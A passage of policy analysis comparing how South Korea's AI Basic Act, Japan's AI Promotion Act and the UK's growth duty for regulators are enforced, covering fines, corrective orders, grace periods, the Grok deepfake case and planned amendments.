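Outside the grace period, enforcement usually begins with a suspected breach. Under Article 40, MSIT can investigate suspected breaches of the transparency duties, the safety duties for high-impact AI, and the frontier duty, including the requirement to submit results to the ministry. Officials can visit a company, examine its records and compel it to hand over data, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can issue a corrective order requiring the company to stop or fix it. A company that disobeys the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000.

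The ministry added Article 40, which gives it this power, at a parliamentary subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, about five weeks before the Act passed, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*. Companies objected. By April 2025, people in the industry feared that one investigation could cripple a start-up, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, and the government promised exceptions. The draft decree of November 2025 let officials skip an investigation if they already had enough evidence or if somebody had complained for an improper purpose. These exceptions would do little to protect a company that had broken the rules.

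For some duties, the ministry can impose a fine without first issuing an order. Chambers lists three grounds for a fine in Article 43(1): failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a required Korean representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Breaching Article 32 is not one of them, so the ministry can fine a frontier developer for such a breach only if the developer disobeys a corrective order. A developer that did no risk assessment for a year could therefore avoid a fine by starting one when ordered to.

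Cooley's summary also mentions fines for refusing an inspection. This is probably a mistake, because the other summaries do not mention them and IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* likewise counts three types of violation. If Cooley is right, a frontier developer could be fined for refusing an inspection, but still not for having no safety programme.

According to the law firm Shin & Kim, a company that breaches the transparency duties by failing to give advance notice can be fined, while failing to label generated content leads to a corrective order.

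| Duty | First sanction available to MSIT | When a fine becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users in advance that a service uses AI | Fine | At once |
| Appointing a Korean representative | Fine | At once |
| Labelling generated content | Corrective order | After the company disobeys |
| Article 32: frontier safety | Corrective order | After the company disobeys |
| Article 34: safety measures for high-impact AI | Corrective order | After the company disobeys |
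| Article 35: trying to assess effects on rights | None | Never |

One argument for issuing corrective orders before fines is that officials and companies can disagree in good faith about whether a risk assessment is adequate, and an order specifies exactly what the company must do. Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, by lawyers at the Korean firm Lee & Ko, presents the mild sanctions as a way to avoid stifling innovation. The drawback is that a company can safely put off the work until an official asks about it.

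### What the threat of a fine is worth

The simplest way to estimate how much a fine deters is to multiply its amount by the chance of having to pay it:

expected fine = chance of being fined × amount of the fine

Suppose a small Korean firm runs a chatbot without telling users that they are talking to AI. If it has a 5 per cent chance of receiving the maximum fine of 30 million won, the expected fine is 1.5 million won (about $1,000). Adding a notice probably costs less than that, so the threat of a fine could work. The maximum fine could also be most of a junior employee's yearly salary, a loss that a small firm would notice.

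For a frontier developer with annual revenue of one trillion won, one of the thresholds for appointing a Korean representative, the maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003 per cent of revenue, or about 16 minutes' worth. A team of ten working on risk assessments, at 150 million won per person, would cost 1.5 billion won a year. That is fifty times the fine, so dismissing the team would save money even if the company paid the maximum every year.

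Because MSIT has to order before it can fine, the real chance is also lower:

chance of being fined = chance of an investigation × chance that it leads to an order × chance that the company disobeys

Multiplying chances of 50, 50 and 10 per cent gives 2.5 per cent, so the expected fine is 750,000 won, or about $500. A developer that intends to obey any order has an expected fine of zero. During the grace period, the chance of an investigation is close to zero for everyone unless someone suffers serious harm.

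These percentages are assumptions. The calculation also leaves out legal fees, management time and any motive other than money, although many companies obey laws without working out the odds of a fine. But no plausible percentages would make 30 million won a large amount for a frontier developer.

Other jurisdictions set higher maximum fines for frontier developers than Korea does. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. IAPP compares Korea's fine with the EU's 7 per cent maximum, which applies only to banned uses of AI. California's frontier law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, in the version its governor agreed to in December 2025, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

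| Law | Maximum fine for a frontier developer | With annual revenue of one trillion won | Can the authority seek a fine for the original breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: AI Basic Act | 30 million won | 30 million won | No, only for disobeying an order |
| European Union: AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 billion won | Yes |
| California: SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 1.5 billion won per violation | Yes |
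| New York: RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | About 1.5 billion won, then 4.5 billion won | Yes |

The European maximum for this developer is a thousand times Korea's, and the gap widens as revenue grows. The two American maximums are fixed amounts that the largest developers could also pay easily. Authorities may charge less than the maximum, but a Korean official who wanted to punish a dangerous omission severely could not do so with a fine.

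### Other reasons to comply

A suspension order could cost a company much more than a fine. Cooley notes that MSIT can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A service that earns 10 billion won a year in Korea would lose about 27 million won in sales per day of suspension, which would exceed the maximum fine after two days.

The weakness is that disobeying a suspension order leads to the same fine of up to 30 million won, so a company considering only the fine would keep the service running and pay. Most companies with Korean customers, staff and bank accounts would probably obey anyway. According to the International Trade Administration, a foreign company already fined for disobeying an order may also have to appoint a Korean representative, even if it is below the usual size thresholds. This gives officials someone to talk to but does not raise the fine.

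In February 2025, Korea's privacy regulator announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese AI app DeepSeek over possible breaches of privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This kind of sanction affects sales directly. The regulator acted under a different law, so the case is only weak evidence of how MSIT would behave, but a frontier developer that also handles personal data has to consider both authorities.

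Publicity may deter companies that depend on trust. It puts more pressure on operators of high-impact AI than on frontier developers, because operators must publish the main parts of their safety measures, while frontier developers report only to the minister. A corrective order against a well-known developer would attract attention if it became public, but the grace period makes one unlikely.

Public contracts give companies an incentive to do safety work. When government agencies choose products that use high-impact AI, they must give priority to those that have been assessed for their effects on fundamental rights. A company that sells to hospitals or city governments may therefore take the Article 35 assessment seriously, even though it cannot be fined for failing to attempt one. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this use of procurement relatively novel. The preference does not extend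 to the frontier programme in Article 32, so doing that work well gives a developer no advantage in a tender.

### The first year in numbers

The best figures on the first year come from the support desk that MSIT opened when the Act took effect. The Korea Software Industry Association, a trade body, runs the desk for the ministry. Companies can seek advice anonymously and in confidence, which makes it easier for them to ask about something they may be doing wrong.

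The desk handled 552 consultations in about ten weeks, 290 of them online, according to Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk*. By late September the online total had reached 461, 조벼리 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Online enquiries therefore fell from about 29 a week to fewer than seven. Some companies may have found answers in the published guidelines and casebook, and others may have lost interest because nobody was going to investigate them. The figures do not distinguish between the two groups.

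Of the 461 online enquiries, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about what counts as high-impact AI. This fits the Act's scope, since its transparency rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses, while Article 32 affects a handful of developers, which can afford their own lawyers.

Critics said companies had little reason to choose an invisible watermark if they had to tell users about it separately. 선지원, a law professor at Hanyang University, objected that people could reasonably disagree about what a "significant" effect is and wanted the term defined in binding rules instead of a ministerial notice.

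Reports on how the Act was working in September, October and December 2026 describe enquiries, complaints and proposed changes, but no investigation, corrective order or fine. MSIT may still have opened a confidential investigation. The ministry had promised not to impose fines during the grace period, so a complete absence of fines would not be evidence of how strictly officials will act afterwards.

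The ministry was also late with its rules. It published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March and one on frontier safety in July, but had adopted neither by 29 October, according to 박동해 (2026) in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*. The statute therefore bound frontier developers for at least nine months without a final notice on how to comply. This makes it harder to justify fining a developer for choosing the wrong method, but it does not excuse a developer that has no risk assessment.

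### Pressure for a longer grace period

On 29 October, the Federation of Korean Industries (한국경제인협회), which represents large companies, announced that it had sent 19 requests to MSIT. In the first, it asked the ministry to treat AI that a company uses only for its own work differently from AI it sells, unless the system is high-impact. It also asked the ministry to narrow the definition of generative AI, because the current wording might cover software that only calculates a score, and to finish the overdue notices.

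The federation also proposed replacing the duty to post safety measures online with a duty on developers to give the information to the companies that use their systems. These companies need it, because developers currently only have to make an effort to share it. But the public could no longer read even a summary, and because fines are mild, this would remove one of the few remaining pressures on a company.

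The Korea Enterprises Federation (경총), an employers' group, asked on 8 December for a longer grace period. *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김시소, 2026) reports that the current one ends in January 2027. MSIT promised "at least" one year, so it can extend the period without breaking that promise. The federation argued that the ministry should settle unclear rules before it punishes anyone. An AI developer quoted in the federation's report worried about having to rebuild a system after building it to the provisional standard.

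The article also cites a January 2026 survey of 101 start-ups, only 2 per cent of which had drawn up a compliance plan and were preparing. That result is a good reason for having had a grace period, but the survey is almost a year old and does not show how many firms are still unprepared.

The federation's argument has some merit because the notice on high-impact AI was still not final in December. But MSIT decides both when to finish the notices and when to end the grace period, so its own delay in finishing the notices becomes a reason to extend the grace period. The ministry could avoid this by extending the grace period only for duties whose details are still missing. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI, for example, needs much less further explanation than the duty to manage frontier risks.

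### "All roar, no bite"

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, predicted most of this before the Act took effect. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min (2025) argued that the government had prioritized industrial promotion so heavily that the Act's regulatory side had become largely symbolic. He was writing about the September 2025 draft decree and could not have known about the January 2026 arrangement.

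Min accused the ministry of postponing the law's consequences and narrowing its duties. He noted that official documents described the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", and he considered the maximum fine nominal. The ministry had not used its power to add to the list of high-impact uses, and the 10²⁶ threshold would exclude nearly all models. An operator could also rely on the developer's safety work, which Min thought would free most businesses from significant responsibility. He expected any serious oversight of AI to come from privacy law.

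Min wrongly described the grace period as lasting several years. The ministry settled on at least one year, although an extension could still prove him right. He was also too optimistic about enforcement. He discussed only the deferral of fines, at a time when the ministry still planned to allow investigations, and the final arrangement was more lenient than the one he criticised.

His claim about operators goes too far, because operators with high-impact systems still have some duties. The complaint about the threshold is also weaker than the one about the fine. A high threshold can make sense if lawmakers want to focus on a few dangerous models, but then the fine should be large enough to matter to the companies that build them.

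The ministry has argued publicly that companies need time and guidance first. It wanted the grace period to give them "preparation time", and it planned to help pay for verification, certification and impact assessments and to offer free expert advice. An official told Asia Business Daily that the Act was "not a regulation intended to punish". Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's director general for AI policy, said after the decree was complete that officials were doing unfamiliar work and had tried to set minimal rules.

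The argument for a grace period is persuasive for small firms. A start-up with no lawyer may not know whether its software is high-impact, and guidance would teach it more than an early fine. Frontier developers, by contrast, have known about the duty since December 2024, employ safety specialists, and have similar obligations in Europe. The ministry could have given start-ups a year's grace period and still asked the few companies above the compute threshold for their risk assessments.

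### Changing the Act before enforcing it

MSIT began to reconsider the Act two months after it took effect. In late March 2026 it formed a reform group of about 50 people, with separate divisions for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A drafting group started turning the reform group's ideas into clauses in September, and the ministry aimed to pursue changes in the last quarter of the year, as 이나연 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. The drafters also considered AI agents and AI that controls physical machines. Where the divisions disagreed sharply, the drafters considered writing two versions of a clause instead of forcing a compromise.

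On 6 November the presidential council on AI strategy adopted a rule that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones. Members of parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, according to 김, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. For companies, the council wants to clarify existing standards before adding duties. It would still support rapid legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing laws cannot handle. Its full-time vice-chair, 하정우, said at the meeting that businesses should be able to predict the law and citizens to feel safe (조벼리, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

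Some of the bills already in parliament would tighten the Act and others would loosen it. 안 describes bills that would tighten it by having the state designate high-risk models and by limiting AI agents' permissions. Another would require public bodies to review security and control access before using AI. A bill from the small Progressive Party would treat AI that assigns work or manages employees as high-impact, which would bring many more employers and software suppliers under Article 34.

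By contrast, a bill from 26 June would state in law that developers may use training data that is not personal information. One from 8 July would exempt simple editing, such as correcting colours, from the labelling duty. A third proposal would have the developer add a machine-readable mark and the company offering the service add a visible label. This would reduce the work for many small operators but give developers a new duty.

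The council's preference for clarification favours the bills on data and labels. The bill on high-risk models could qualify under the exception for real dangers, and it would let the state regulate dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. But its sponsors would also have to consider the penalties, because if parliament adds the new duty without changing Article 43, the developer of a model that the state has designated a grave risk could still be fined no more than 30 million won, and only after disobeying an order.

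## A duty to cooperate without penalties: Japan's AI Promotion Act

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, businesses have a duty to cooperate, and officials can study harmful cases and give companies guidance. Officials cannot issue corrective orders under the Act, whereas in Korea a frontier developer that disobeys such an order risks a small fine. The chapters on the basic plan and the headquarters took effect last, on 1 September 2025, according to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office.

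### A law for catching up

The government worried that Japan was falling behind in AI. Stanford University's 2024 index ranked the country twelfth in the world for private investment in AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Government surveys cited in slides from Japan's Cabinet Office found that 9.1 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI in 2023 and 26.7 per cent had tried it by 2024, compared with 68.8 per cent in the United States and 81.2 per cent in China in 2024.

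Officials also asked people in Japan why they did not use AI. About 40 per cent saw no need for it, and 39 per cent did not know how. Only about 4 per cent mentioned leaks, security or safety. These answers suggest that fear keeps few individuals from using AI, so safety rules would probably do little to speed up their adoption of it. Companies may be different, and clearer rules could help them. Shinichi Yamaguchi, a researcher on the government's expert panel, said in April 2026 that companies had once lacked staff and knowledge but now hesitated because of vague worries about data leaks and the law, according to minutes published by the Cabinet Office.

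Most of the Act deals with promotion. The government has to support research (Article 11), open up computing facilities and data sets (Article 12), train specialists (Article 14) and educate the public (Article 15). It also has to use AI in its own offices (Article 4). Article 20 makes the headquarters under the prime minister responsible for preparing the AI Basic Plan and coordinating important measures, but not for enforcement.

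### The verbs

The official translation uses a different verb for almost everyone the Act mentions, and these differences decide how much force each provision has.

| Article | Who has to act | Wording | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Universities and research institutes | "endeavor to cooperate" | Help with government measures |
| 7 | Businesses that develop, supply or use AI | "is to endeavor" | Use AI to become more efficient and create new industries |
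| 7 | The same businesses | "must cooperate" | Help with government measures |
| 8 | Citizens | "are to endeavor" | Learn about AI and help with government measures |
| 13 | National government | "is to establish" | Guidelines that follow international norms |
| 16 | National government | "is to collect", "analyze", "give guidance, advice" | Study trends and cases of harm, then respond |
| 25(1) | Headquarters | "may request" | Documents and explanations from public bodies |
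| 25(2) | Headquarters | "may ask for" | Cooperation from anyone else |

The Act says businesses "must cooperate" (協力しなければならない), which is the usual Japanese wording for a legal obligation. The Future of Privacy Forum says they must only "endeavor to cooperate", but its analysis relied on a machine translation. The Cabinet Office's summary also uses the stronger wording.

The Act is less clear about what businesses must cooperate with. Article 7 refers to the government's measures under Article 4, which are measures to promote AI research and use. The duty probably covers requests for safety tests, because Article 4 measures must follow the Act's basic principles, and Article 3(4) calls for transparency and other steps against misuse. But a safety request comes under the duty only as part of promoting AI properly. A company's lawyer could still argue that the duty covers a request to share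 training data with a university but not a request for safety tests.

The Article 13 guidelines, which the headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025, add little detail to the duty. Under them, businesses and research institutes should set up internal AI governance, be open with the people their systems affect, use technical means to achieve sufficient safety, and consider the interests of those who own data. According to the Cabinet Office, the guidelines encourage voluntary efforts. Neither they nor Article 7 sets out a test that developers must run or a deadline for reporting.

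Article 16 sets out in some detail what the government should do about a harmful case, but it does not require a company to answer questions, hand over files or let inspectors in. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, told the expert panel in April 2026 that the government gathers information under Article 16 on a voluntary basis and needed to make its guidance more effective. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer and another panel member, was more optimistic and wanted officials to use Article 16 quickly against malicious infringements and make as much use as possible of the existing Act.

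### How guidance can bind

Japanese ministries have long steered companies through administrative guidance, meaning requests and advice without legal force. A bank, for example, usually follows such guidance because it will later need the same ministry's approval for something else. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating a company worse for refusing, but the bank can't be sure that a refusal won't count against it.

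A duty to cooperate without penalties works best where a company and a ministry deal with each other repeatedly. Japan has no general licence for releasing an AI model, and the Cabinet Office, which handles the AI Strategy Headquarters' affairs, makes few other decisions that an AI developer depends on. An electronics group that also wants subsidies for a chip factory has much more reason to stay on good terms with the government than a company that only develops AI.

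Publicity is another source of pressure. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese news reports that the government could probably name companies in serious cases, and it expects this to deter firms that value their reputation in Japan. Article 16 does not mention naming companies, so officials would have to rely on its closing words, "other necessary measures". A minister can also simply mention a company at a press conference.

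The state is also a large AI customer. About 180,000 government employees are using its AI platform, GENAI. The government says it will take the lead in procuring AI appropriately, so a supplier that wants a contract has a reason to follow the guidelines. But neither of Japan's two AI Basic Plans makes following them a condition of a contract.

Other laws that carry penalties still apply to AI. The Cabinet Office describes the AI Promotion Act as an addition to the criminal code and the laws for individual industries. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law lets companies share personal data without consent for AI development that counts as compiling statistics, and it introduces penalties for breaking the conditions. Companies get easier access to data but risk punishment if they abuse it, which is a more conventional bargain than the one in the AI Promotion Act. Copyright owners can sue, and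 the government is preparing guidelines on when copying someone's voice is unlawful. These laws are better suited to harm that has already happened to an identifiable person than to the risk that a model might help somebody attack a power grid.

Suppose an American frontier developer has five salespeople in Tokyo and sells access to its model over the internet. Japanese officials suspect that the model can write working attack code, and they ask for its test results. Article 7 appears to apply, since it covers anyone who intends to provide AI products or services. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a lawyers' guide, calls the obligations on companies limited but advises foreign firms doing AI business in Japan to consider the Act. The Act does not require a local representative, unlike Korea's, which requires one for large foreign companies. If the developer declines the request, it loses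 no licence and pays no fine, though it may get a few days of bad press in Japan.

The developer might cooperate anyway to please Japanese corporate customers or win government work. But the government plans to use frontier AI to search its own systems for security flaws, and the strongest models come from American companies. Needing access to those models makes it harder for officials to threaten the companies that own them.

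### The two AI Basic Plans

The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) and *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) share the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and have the same four sections of measures.

| Part | First plan | Second plan |
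|---|---|---|
| Principles | Innovation alongside risk reduction; quick adjustment; joined-up domestic and foreign policy | The same three, plus trial, learning and iteration |
| 1. Using AI | Generative AI for ministry staff; subsidies for small firms | AI agents at the centre; strategies for selected industries; rules for agents in public offices |
| 2. Developing AI | Data centres, chips, Japanese-language data, robots | Industry-specific AI and robots as priorities; less dependence on any one country or company; investment projections |
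| 3. Governance | Guidelines; studies of deepfakes and other misuse; more staff to evaluate models | Evaluation of frontier AI; a cybersecurity programme; review of the AI Promotion Act itself; advice for people harmed by AI |
| 4. Society | Retraining; research on jobs and civil liability | Reorganising work around AI; responsibility for harm when agents are involved; training for five types of AI user and specialist |

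The first plan had no separate measures for frontier models. In the second, the government promises to evaluate "highly capable frontier AI" to deter events that threaten national security, and to lead international talks on governing it. A June draft, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), used "high-performance AI" in places where the final text uses the new term. The final plan does not define that term, by training compute or otherwise, so developers can't determine from it whether their models qualify.

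The government's view of cyber risk changed the most. In December 2025 it mainly wanted to improve how the police dealt with AI-assisted attacks and fraud. By July it was worried about agents that find a weakness, plan an attack and carry it out on their own. Its response, Project YATA-Shield, includes warning operators of critical infrastructure, starting work in finance that other industries can copy, and using frontier AI to search government systems for flaws. Officials will also alert software vendors and collect information on how capable models are at hacking. These measures give work to ministries, infrastructure operators and software vendors, but they do not oblige the developer of a dangerous model to do anything.

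The first plan treated AI agents mostly as a technology to promote. The second adds the risks that one malfunction could set off others and that nobody may know who was responsible. The government will write rules for public bodies that introduce agents and keep studying who should be liable for damage. It also wants evaluators to examine technical controls on models, whether people can trace what a model did, and how to share information in a crisis. Ministries are supposed to use the results when they revise their rules, which the first plan did not provide for.

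The plans' investment figures are harder to compare. A draft of the first plan set targets of nearly $6.4 billion in private investment and of AI use by 50 per cent of the population, later rising to 80 per cent, according to TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025). The English text of the adopted plan has neither target. A footnote in the second plan gives much larger sums for public and private investment up to the 2040 financial year. The translation is garbled, but it most plausibly means 23.1 trillion yen for industry-specific AI, 10.5 trillion for AI robots and 68 trillion for semiconductors. These are projections rather than budgeted sums, and they total 101.6 trillion yen, or about $640 billion.

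The first plan's one clear safety target was to double the staff of Japan's AI safety institute. It cited the British institute's roughly 200 staff and initial budget of about £100 million as a benchmark. The second plan also calls for more staff but gives no number. Testing models costs far less than building chip factories, so the gap between the sums doesn't prove neglect, but neither plan says how much the government intends to spend on safety.

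### The first studies under Article 16

Officials started using Article 16 before the headquarters existed. In September 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office reported on two studies, one on AI that makes sexual deepfakes and the other on AI used in hiring and staff evaluation.

For the first, officials checked about 50 web apps that had reportedly been able to make sexual deepfakes. Only a few still could. Cloud providers had cut off the others or told their operators to disable the function, because the apps broke the providers' terms of service. Enforcing these private contracts seems to have worked better than government guidance would have, since a web app can't run without a server. But cloud providers can't switch off software that people download and run on their own computers. Officials found more than 10,000 downloadable image and video generators, some of which could make sexual deepfakes,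 and instructions simple enough for schoolchildren to follow.

A charity that helps victims told officials that the targets had shifted from mainly celebrities to ordinary people. It had seen more cases in March and April, possibly because people were misusing photographs from school graduation albums. Much of the sharing took place in closed groups, and the Cabinet Office admitted that it had probably not seen the full extent of it.

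The hiring study found no major problem. AI was still uncommon in this field. In Japan, 11 per cent of companies used it to evaluate staff, compared with 90 per cent in the United States, and 22 per cent of young job seekers had experienced an AI interview. Officials interviewed a few leading developers, all of which had taken steps to keep their systems fair and transparent. But companies that agree to an interview about fairness may well be more careful than others. The Cabinet Office noted that many other companies were now selling AI interview systems, perhaps with less attention to fairness. Because it relied on voluntary cooperation, it could not make those companies explain their practices.

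Both studies ended with promises to keep watching and consider measures if needed. They gave the government useful facts, especially about the cloud providers, but the report mentions no guidance to any company.

### Grok

The Act's first prominent test involved a foreign developer, xAI. Between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, its model Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images of people who had not consented, and about 23,000 of them probably showed minors. These figures may be rough because they come from OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a summary labelled "AI generated".

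On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp, which runs the social network where people were using Grok, to make immediate improvements. The company had not replied. Onoda promised to examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing changed, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Officials also asked X in writing how it prevented violations of privacy and of people's rights over their own image, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

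The request seems to have come before any formal step under the AI Promotion Act, so it probably does not count as enforcement. According to a Kyodo report carried by Bernama (2026), the government wanted X to report its plans and might issue guidance under the Act if it saw no improvement. News reports do not give a legal basis for the request. The questions could count as information-gathering under Article 16 or as a request for cooperation under Article 25, or officials may simply have written a letter, as they could have done without the Act.

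According to Invezz, the Cabinet Office was also trying to coordinate possible steps with the Justice Ministry, the police and the communications ministry. Those bodies work with older laws, some of which carry penalties. None of the reports mentions a penalty or order against X in Japan. The July 2026 plan refers to recent cases that may have infringed people's rights over their own image, but it does not mention X or any guidance to the company.

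On 14 January, two days before Onoda spoke, xAI said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The change applied to all users, including paying ones, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Cabinet Office may have written to the company before the change, but Japan was only one source of pressure. Canada, California, France and the European Union were investigating, and Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok. The restrictions in those three countries probably worried the company more than the Cabinet Office's letter, which it had not answered.

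As part of its response, X said it would block users from creating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where this is illegal, as Bernama's *Irish AI Minister Voices Concerns About X's Grok Tool* (2026) reports. The AI Promotion Act does not make any image illegal, so whether this block protected people in Japan depended on other Japanese laws, and a duty to cooperate could not fill a gap in them.

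X was also easier to pressure than most foreign developers. It had tens of millions of users in Japan, so the government could embarrass it in front of a large domestic audience. Public criticism would have less effect on a developer that sells its model only to businesses.

### A flexible base or a safety label

Defenders of the Act can point to how quickly the government moved to strengthen it. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working and take any steps it finds necessary. The July 2026 plan extended this to a continuous review of AI rules, including the Act. In November, less than 15 months after the last chapters took effect, officials outlined an amendment with penalties. They already had a headquarters, guidelines and an expert panel, and they had learned from real cases where guidance fell short. A strict law proposed in 2025 might have taken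 parliament years to pass, and it might have focused on hiring software and missed autonomous cyberattacks.

Critics can reply that a government can propose amendments to any law, even one without a review clause. Meanwhile, Japan could not make a frontier developer test a model or report an accident during a period of rapid progress in AI. The working group drafting the amendment has in effect accepted part of this criticism. According to 日本時事新聞, the group's draft of 11 November would let officials first recommend changes to a provider that fell short of the new safety duties and then order them, with penalties for not complying with the order.

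The critics describe the current Act more accurately than its defenders do. Its safety provisions have produced guidelines and studies, but there is no known case in which they forced a company to do something. The defenders may still be right about the longer term if parliament passes the amendment soon and the final version covers the most important models.

Kyodo reported in November that the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to talk, but had not decided which companies the rules should cover, according to *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (IT之家, 2026). Different companies may do the basic research, build a model and offer it to users. By the end of the month, the outline covered companies that develop or operate high-performance AI and required them to report serious incidents, according to a later IT之家 article that also cited Kyodo. Neither article gives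 a numerical threshold.

Japan is also continuing its promotional work. In late November, the government's council on regulatory reform began discussing which rules hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, and it plans to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Japan could therefore tighten its rules for a few powerful models while loosening them for most other uses of AI. These changes are compatible because a model that can hack into a bank needs different rules from a delivery robot.

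The details of the penalties are less certain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures. The article comes from a small technology site, and the bill could still change. If the figure is right, the maximum fine would be about thirty times Korea's but still minor for a large frontier developer. Inspections could matter more, since they would let officials check a company's answers. But if a foreign developer keeps its engineers and test records in California, officials might be able to inspect only its Tokyo sales office.

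## Growth duties and regulatory sandboxes: the United Kingdom's regulators

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so its regulators apply older laws on medicines, workplaces, personal data and other subjects. These laws already give many regulators the powers to inspect and punish that Japan's government wants to add to its AI law. The medicines regulator (MHRA) treats hospital software that reads X-rays as a medical device. The Health and Safety Executive applies the law on safety at work to warehouse robots. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies data protection law to almost any system that handles personal data.

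The government wants to keep this arrangement. In the House of Lords on 26 March 2026, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked for a single AI bill for all sectors. Baroness Lloyd, a minister for business and technology, replied that the government preferred to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to the official record, Hansard (2026). She treated superintelligent AI as a separate matter and pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's testing.

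### The duty to consider growth

The growth duty in section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015* requires these regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when they carry out the functions that the section covers. In particular, they must consider how important it is for growth that they act "only when it is needed" and proportionately. The duty could affect whether a regulator sends an AI company a warning letter or requires it to withdraw a product.

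According to the official notes to the *Deregulation Act 2015*, an earlier review had found that regulators tended to treat growth as less important than their statutory duties. The Act's remedy was mild, because in English law a body that must "have regard to" something has to consider it properly but can normally decide how much weight to give it. A court may overturn a decision if the regulator ignored growth or reached an irrational conclusion, but not because the judge would have struck a different balance. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) points out that the duty does not require decisions that promote growth. The MHRA could withdraw a product even after concluding that doing so would harm the economy.

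Ministers decide by order which regulatory functions the duty covers. The duty took effect on 29 March 2017, and ministers extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Growth Duty*. The business department's list of regulators covered by the duty includes the MHRA, the ICO and the Health and Safety Executive. The list is unreliable, however, because ten of the 62 regulators on it told the National Audit Office that the duty did not apply to them, and the department has accepted only a few of the corrections.

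The growth duty does not cover the two main financial regulators. Since 2023 they have had an objective to support competitiveness and growth, secondary to their main objectives. This is still stronger than a duty to have regard to growth, because a regulator is supposed to pursue its objectives.

### What the existing duty has changed

The best evidence comes from the National Audit Office's survey of 56 regulators in the summer of 2025. Forty said they had done something differently because of the duty. Of those forty, 60 per cent had discussed it at board meetings and 35 per cent had changed their decision criteria or internal reporting. Only 13 per cent, about five regulators or roughly one in eleven of all those surveyed, said they had changed regulatory decisions.

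The auditors did not check these answers, but they do give some examples. The energy regulator, Ofgem, said the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of extra investment in electricity transmission. The ICO made an online tool that generates privacy notices, and about 6,000 businesses used it in its first months. Neither example involves leniency towards a dangerous product, but a regulator that had been lenient would be unlikely to report it in a survey about supporting growth.

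The business department did not monitor the growth duty at all between 2017 and 2023, and when it asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 of 60 regulators sent complete ones. Regulators appeared before parliamentary committees 1,084 times between 2013 and 2025, but only four hearings covered the duty. The National Audit Office could not tell whether the duty had helped growth. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on safety either, so its history offers little evidence that a stronger duty would raise growth or weaken enforcement.

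### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The government promised a stronger growth duty in October 2025, along with a public dashboard of regulators' performance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The government announces stronger duty for regulators to prioritise growth* (2025). In May 2026 it announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws it plans to pass. The bill does not appear to have reached parliament yet, so the government's descriptions are the only guide to what it will contain. In September the chancellor, John Healey, was still promising that the bill's sandbox powers would be usable in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026).

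The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) give the fullest description of the bill. It would give a list of leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, a "clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth" and require them to report on it. The notes also say that regulators must continue to prioritise their core duties. Regulators can do both when a decision serves growth and safety together. When the two conflict, as they may when an inspector has to decide whether to close a factory, the wording of the bill will have to settle which comes first.

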